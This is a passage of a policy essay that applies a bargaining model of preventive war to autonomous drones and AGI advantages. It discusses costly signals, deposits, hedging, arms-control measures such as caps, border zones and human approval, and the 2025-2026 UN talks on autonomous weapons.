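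In Chadefaux's model, a state that hands over part of the stock no longer has it, but a state that hands over its targeting software would still have a perfect copy. Sharing the software could still reduce the shift by strengthening Northland, but Northland might suspect hidden faults in it and could study it for ways to defeat Southland's drones. Southland could also scrap its drones, but that would reassure Northland only until Southland could replace them.

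A limit on the pace of deployment can do more to prevent war than a longer moratorium, provided that Northland can see whether Southland is keeping to it. Suppose Southland promises to field nothing for three years and then fields everything at once. Just before the three years are up, Northland will face its original choice between a peace worth 5.14 and a war worth 6.3, and it will attack. If Southland instead fields its drones in four equal yearly steps, starting next year, peace is worth 6.46 to Northland from the outset and a deal is possible.

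### Promises backed by a cost

*Demonstrating Restraint*, by the AI governance researchers Liam Patell and Oliver Guest, examines how the United States could reassure its rivals if it seemed likely to develop AGI well before them. They want to remove the fear that the United States would use AGI to threaten another country's survival, which they call "trampling". They draw on the theory of costly signals, which are statements or actions that a state backs with something it would mind losing. The theory distinguishes four kinds of cost by when the state incurs them and whether its later behaviour changes the amount.

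| Kind of cost | When the state pays | Effect of keeping its word | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later | It pays nothing | A public promise, which damages its reputation if broken |
| Sunk | Now | None | The expense of mobilising troops |
| Instalment | Later | None | The upkeep of a base abroad |
| Reducible | Now | It recovers some or all of the cost | Money held in escrow |

Sunk and instalment costs work poorly here, because an aggressive state will pay them too. Suppose Southland is either contented, and willing to leave Northland just enough to prevent a war, or grasping, and certain to demand all it can get. A contented Southland gains 1 by avoiding an attack this year, so it would spend up to 1 on looking peaceful. A grasping Southland gains at least 2.16 and would spend more, so Northland would learn nothing from the spending. Patell and Guest make the same argument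 about AGI, where the gap between the two types' gains would be much wider.

A state ties its hands by making a commitment that changes what it will later want to do. Patell and Guest cite Takei, who concluded from a survey experiment that the political damage from breaking a promise can make reassurances credible. But they doubt that American voters would punish a leader for breaking a promise to an adversary if the United States benefited. Other countries normally punish bad faith in later dealings, but a state with overwhelming power might no longer need to deal with them.

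Southland could also use a reducible cost, which does not depend on anyone's disapproval. It would place assets with a third party, which would return them if Southland kept its word and give them to Northland if it did not. In the example, the deposit must be worth at least 1.29 years of the valley's benefits. Losing a deposit of that size would reduce what Southland could gain by fighting next year from 5.4 to 4.11, which is low enough for Northland to prefer peace now. The deposit would have to stay in place for as long as Northland relied on the promise. One risk is that Northland would have a motive to invent a violation and claim the deposit.

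Nobody has tried such a scheme for weapons, and the nearest real case is discouraging. Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022 even though it held large central bank reserves in Western countries, which then froze about $300 billion of them. But Russia had never pledged the reserves as a guarantee and may not have expected to lose them.

### Shifting power and changing intentions

Patell and Guest identify two problems that affect all these signals. The first is that power shifts, so a penalty that looks large today may look trivial to a country that AGI has made far richer and stronger. The second is that intentions change, because new leaders take office and existing ones may become more ambitious as domination comes within reach.

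The first problem is much milder when the lead is in drones. The leading country would still need trade and allies, so others could punish it for breaking a promise, and its gain from doing so would be limited. In the example, a deposit worth a little over a year of the valley's benefits is enough, but there may be no deposit large enough for a state that expects to dominate the world.

The second problem is almost as large for drones. Suppose Northland fully trusts Southland's present leaders to keep to the old division of the valley, which gives Northland at most 73 per cent. If there is a 10 per cent chance each year that a greedy government will permanently replace them, peace is worth about 6.29 to Northland, and it still prefers to attack. Personal trust between leaders would therefore do little to prevent war unless institutions made it hard for their successors to change course. Patell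 and Guest suggest that regular diplomacy can help by giving rivals new evidence of each other's intentions, although they regard private assurances as weak evidence because leaders give up nothing by making them.

Their most encouraging argument is that restraint does not have to be certain. Rivals may doubt that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States will get one, or that it would use one against them. In the example, Northland keeps the peace if it thinks there is at least a 48 per cent chance that Southland will always keep to the old division. Doubts about whether the drones will work also help. If Northland thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that they will work and a 70 per cent chance that Southland would then exploit them, the combined danger is 49 per cent, just under the 52 per cent limit for peace.

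### Giving up the ability to attack

A state could also remove its own option to exploit an advantage, which Patell and Guest call a foreclosure guarantee. For AGI, this would mean building systems that either lacked dangerous abilities, such as the ability to design decisive weapons, or reliably refused to use those abilities. A rival that was sure of the guarantee would have no reason to fear the AI.

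Patell and Guest think the guarantee would be very hard to provide. Developers cannot yet make AI systems refuse reliably. A rival would have to check both that the known systems were harmless and that there were no secret ones. A harmless system might still invent a technology with military uses, or help to build a successor without the same limits. Patell and Guest discuss special chips that could restrict what an AI system does, but quote an estimate that the technology might need "several years" of development.

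The idea is easier to apply to a weapon. A drone cannot choose its own targets without an onboard computer that can recognise them, and an inspector can see that the computer is missing. Guarantees about inventions and successor systems matter less, because a drone does no research. But the computer costs a few hundred dollars, so the guarantee lasts only until someone installs one. The guarantee would be weak for a small drone that a workshop could refit, and stronger for a large uncrewed jet, because engineers would have to redesign its airframe and electronics.

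In the model, a guarantee of this kind reduces Δ. Its main danger is that a state may give up a capability and then discover that its rival has secretly kept one. Another option is to adapt a proposal by Patell and Guest for AI systems in general, and give military software written instructions to respect other countries' borders. Because the owner could delete these instructions, they would be less risky than the guarantee but also less reassuring.

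### How precautions can make cooperation more informative

A declining state can take limited precautions against a rising rival without either fully trusting or confronting it. *Hedging for Better Bets* (2019), by the political scientist Brandon Yoder, models this option. The precautions make the rising state's cooperation more informative, because they reduce what an aggressive state could gain by pretending to be friendly.

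Suppose that a grasping Southland could seize a small disputed island now, worth 0.5 to it, but that this would reveal its aims and lead Northland to block its later gains in the valley. If Northland takes no precautions, those later gains are worth 2.43 today, so a grasping Southland leaves the island alone, just as a contented one would, and Northland cannot tell which it faces. If Northland instead builds enough drones of its own to cut the expected shift from 30 points to 5, the later gains are worth only about 0.4, and a grasping Southland takes the island. If Southland still leaves it alone, Northland has good reason to think that Southland is contented.

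Hedging therefore lowers Δ and also gives Northland better information about Southland's intentions. West Germany's rearmament in the 1950s is consistent with this. Allied troops stayed on its territory, and it promised not to make nuclear, biological or chemical weapons. But France also needed West German help against the Soviet Union, so the case is not a clean test. Hedging can fail if a country overdoes it. If Northland armed heavily enough to gain a lead, it could provoke an attack, and if a contented Southland expected hostility whatever it did, it would have no reason to cooperate.

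### Protecting, threatening and reassuring

In his chapter for the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Mueller describes three ways to avert a preventive attack. A state can protect what its rival might attack, threaten the rival with losses if it attacks, or reassure the rival that an attack is unnecessary. To compare these, suppose a strike would delay Southland's drones by three years, a delay worth 0.66 to Northland. The strike has a 60 per cent chance of success, and Northland expects to lose 0.3 through expense and retaliation. Its average gain is 0.6 × 0.66 = 0.40, which exceeds the expected loss, so it attacks.

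Any of Mueller's approaches could change that decision. If Southland spreads out its factories and cuts the chance of success to 40 per cent, the strike gains Northland only 0.26. If Southland threatens retaliation that raises Northland's expected losses to 0.45, the strike is no longer worthwhile. If Southland persuades Northland that Southland is only 50 per cent likely to exploit its drones, the delay is worth half as much, and the strike gains only 0.20.

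Protection, threats and reassurance each have risks. New shelters and scattered factories take time to build, and Northland may attack before they are finished. Threats give Northland a reason to arm and are hard to distinguish from preparations for an attack. Reassurance usually requires Southland to reveal something or give something up, which Northland may use against it. Protection seems the safest of the three for small drones, which a country can already make in many places. An attacker with little to lose may still try, so protection works best when combined with some prospect of retaliation.

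Frelinger and Mueller's rideout strategy, the RAND proposal mentioned earlier, would have the United States build resilience instead of racing to reach AGI first. Northland, a declining state that fears drones, could likewise invest in nets, decoys, air defences and spare command posts instead of attacking Southland or rushing out weapons of its own. In the simple formula based on relative strength, Southland's chance of winning rises from 30 to 60 per cent if drones make it three and a half times as strong. If Northland's defences halve that factor, the chance rises only to about 43 per cent, a shift of 13 points, which is less than the 16 points that would make war rational.

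Nets, jamming and interceptors have all reduced the damage that drones do in Ukraine. Defences also alarm a rival less than new offensive weapons do. But if Northland's defences allowed it to absorb Southland's retaliation, it could attack more safely. Southland might therefore prefer that Northland defend its cities and supply roads rather than forces massed at the border.

### What an agreement could limit

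A treaty could restrict how many weapons a state has, what the weapons can do, or how the state uses them. These limits affect different parts of the model.

| Measure | What it changes | Evidence | How it could backfire |
|---|---|---|---|
| A cap on the number of large drones | Lowers Δ | Treaties between the world wars limited battleships, which spies could count | States spend the money on uncapped weapons, as navies did on cruisers after 1922 |
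| A cap on range, or a drone-free zone at the border | Lowers the first-strike advantage | A 1987 treaty eliminated a whole class of American and Soviet missiles | The side that re-enters the zone first gains an advantage |
| Inspection | Raises the chance of detecting a hidden programme (s) | UN inspectors in Iraq were right in 2003, although the war went ahead | Inspectors learn where the weapons are and how to defeat them |
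| Advance notice of exercises | Reduces false alarms about an imminent attack | From 1987 European states gave 42 days' notice of large exercises | An exercise can hide an attack, as Russian drills did before the 2022 invasion of Ukraine |
| Human approval of each attack | Lowers Δ by tying the number of weapons to the number of operators, and slows accidental exchanges | In RAND's 2020 wargame, machine speed caused escalation that players had not intended | A state can abandon the rule suddenly by changing its software |

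A border zone needs to remove only part of the first-strike advantage to make a stable division possible. In the earlier example, attacking first was worth 15 percentage points and the two countries' combined cost of war was 10, so no division of the valley was stable. If a zone reduced the advantage to 8 points, some divisions would be stable, but only within a range equal to 2 per cent of the valley. A zone would have to be very wide to work against drones that can fly 200 kilometres. No zone would have prevented Ukraine's 2025 attack on Russian airfields, which used drones smuggled into Russia.

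Campaigners most often want the rule on human approval, but by itself it does little to reduce the fear of future weakness. If both countries keep large fleets that could operate autonomously, each must worry that the other will switch its fleet to autonomous operation within a few days. The agreement would then have replaced a gradual shift in power with the greater danger of a sudden one. A cap on large drones would reduce that risk by limiting how many weapons a state could convert. Two rivals could therefore sensibly adopt both measures, relying mainly on the cap.

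Software is hard to inspect because it can change after the inspector leaves. In 2013 the physicists Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed checking records instead. A state would store what the operator saw and ordered in each attack, along with a digital fingerprint that would expose any later change to the record. If another country alleged that a weapon had acted alone, inspectors could ask for only the record of that attack, which would protect most military secrets. The records could show that a person had approved past attacks, but could not rule out that the weapons would be switched to a different mode in the next war, so they would help more with accountability than with reducing the incentive for preventive war.

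### Where the UN talks stand

The main international talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons considered especially cruel or indiscriminate. Its members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement. A United Nations (2025) document records that a group of government experts had been working since 2023 under instructions to "consider and formulate" elements of an agreement without deciding whether it would be binding.

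The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a December 2025 draft of what the experts had provisionally agreed, would prohibit autonomous weapons that cannot comply with the laws of war. It asks states to ensure "context-appropriate human judgement and control" over other autonomous weapons, partly by limiting the types of target, the duration and area of an operation, and the number of attacks a weapon can make on its own. States should also be able to deactivate these weapons in time and should prevent them from substantially changing their own missions through learning.

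The limits on area and number of attacks would restrict large swarms, so they could reduce Δ if states kept to them. But the draft is meant to protect civilians and soldiers from unlawful attacks, and it contains no cap on stockpiles of lawful weapons, no international inspection and no duty to notify rivals of deployments. It only encourages states to share their practices for legal reviews, and lets them withhold information for security or commercial reasons. A state that feared a rival's future strength would therefore learn little about that strength from the draft.

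The experts adopted a final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, after 30 days of formal meetings over three years. The following week, the group's chair acknowledged that member states still had differences, according to an automatic transcript of a preparatory meeting for the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Austria complained that a few delegations had forced late changes and the deletion of important paragraphs. Russia said it saw no convincing case for new restrictions and wanted each state to decide how to exercise human control. China welcomed the report and called for a mandate that everyone could accept.

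Support for negotiations was much broader in the UN General Assembly, where no state has a veto. On 29 October its First Committee, which handles disarmament, voted 163 to 5, with nine abstentions, for a resolution urging the CCW to move to negotiations. Løvold (2026) reports in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* that the United States, Russia, Belarus, North Korea and Israel voted against it. Such resolutions are not binding, and this one left open whether the eventual instrument would be binding.

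At the CCW's review conference in November, most members wanted to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that the wording weakened during the last night, when "negotiate" became "elaborate" and a reference to prohibitions and restrictions disappeared. Løvold favours a treaty, but other accounts report the same outcome. According to Jurist, the expert group now has 2027 and 2028 to draft an instrument, and states will decide only afterwards whether to make it binding. The Swiss government called the outcome a "significant step forward", while the International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear negotiating mandate.

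In Chadefaux's model, a rising state limits its own weapons because it would otherwise be attacked. American and Russian resistance to binding limits suggests that neither government thinks its drones put it in danger of attack, or that each values the weapons more than reassuring its rivals. Their nuclear forces may explain some of that confidence. States without nuclear weapons have more to gain from limits and can adopt them without waiting for the CCW.

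The countries that want a treaty could negotiate one elsewhere, as others did when they banned anti-personnel landmines in 1997, but it would not reassure anyone about American or Russian weapons unless those two countries joined. Neighbours could also agree on limits between themselves, tailored to the weapons they fear most. For example, two countries that both import their large drones could cap the number they buy and ask the supplier to confirm deliveries. This would require far less access to their bases than a search for hidden software.
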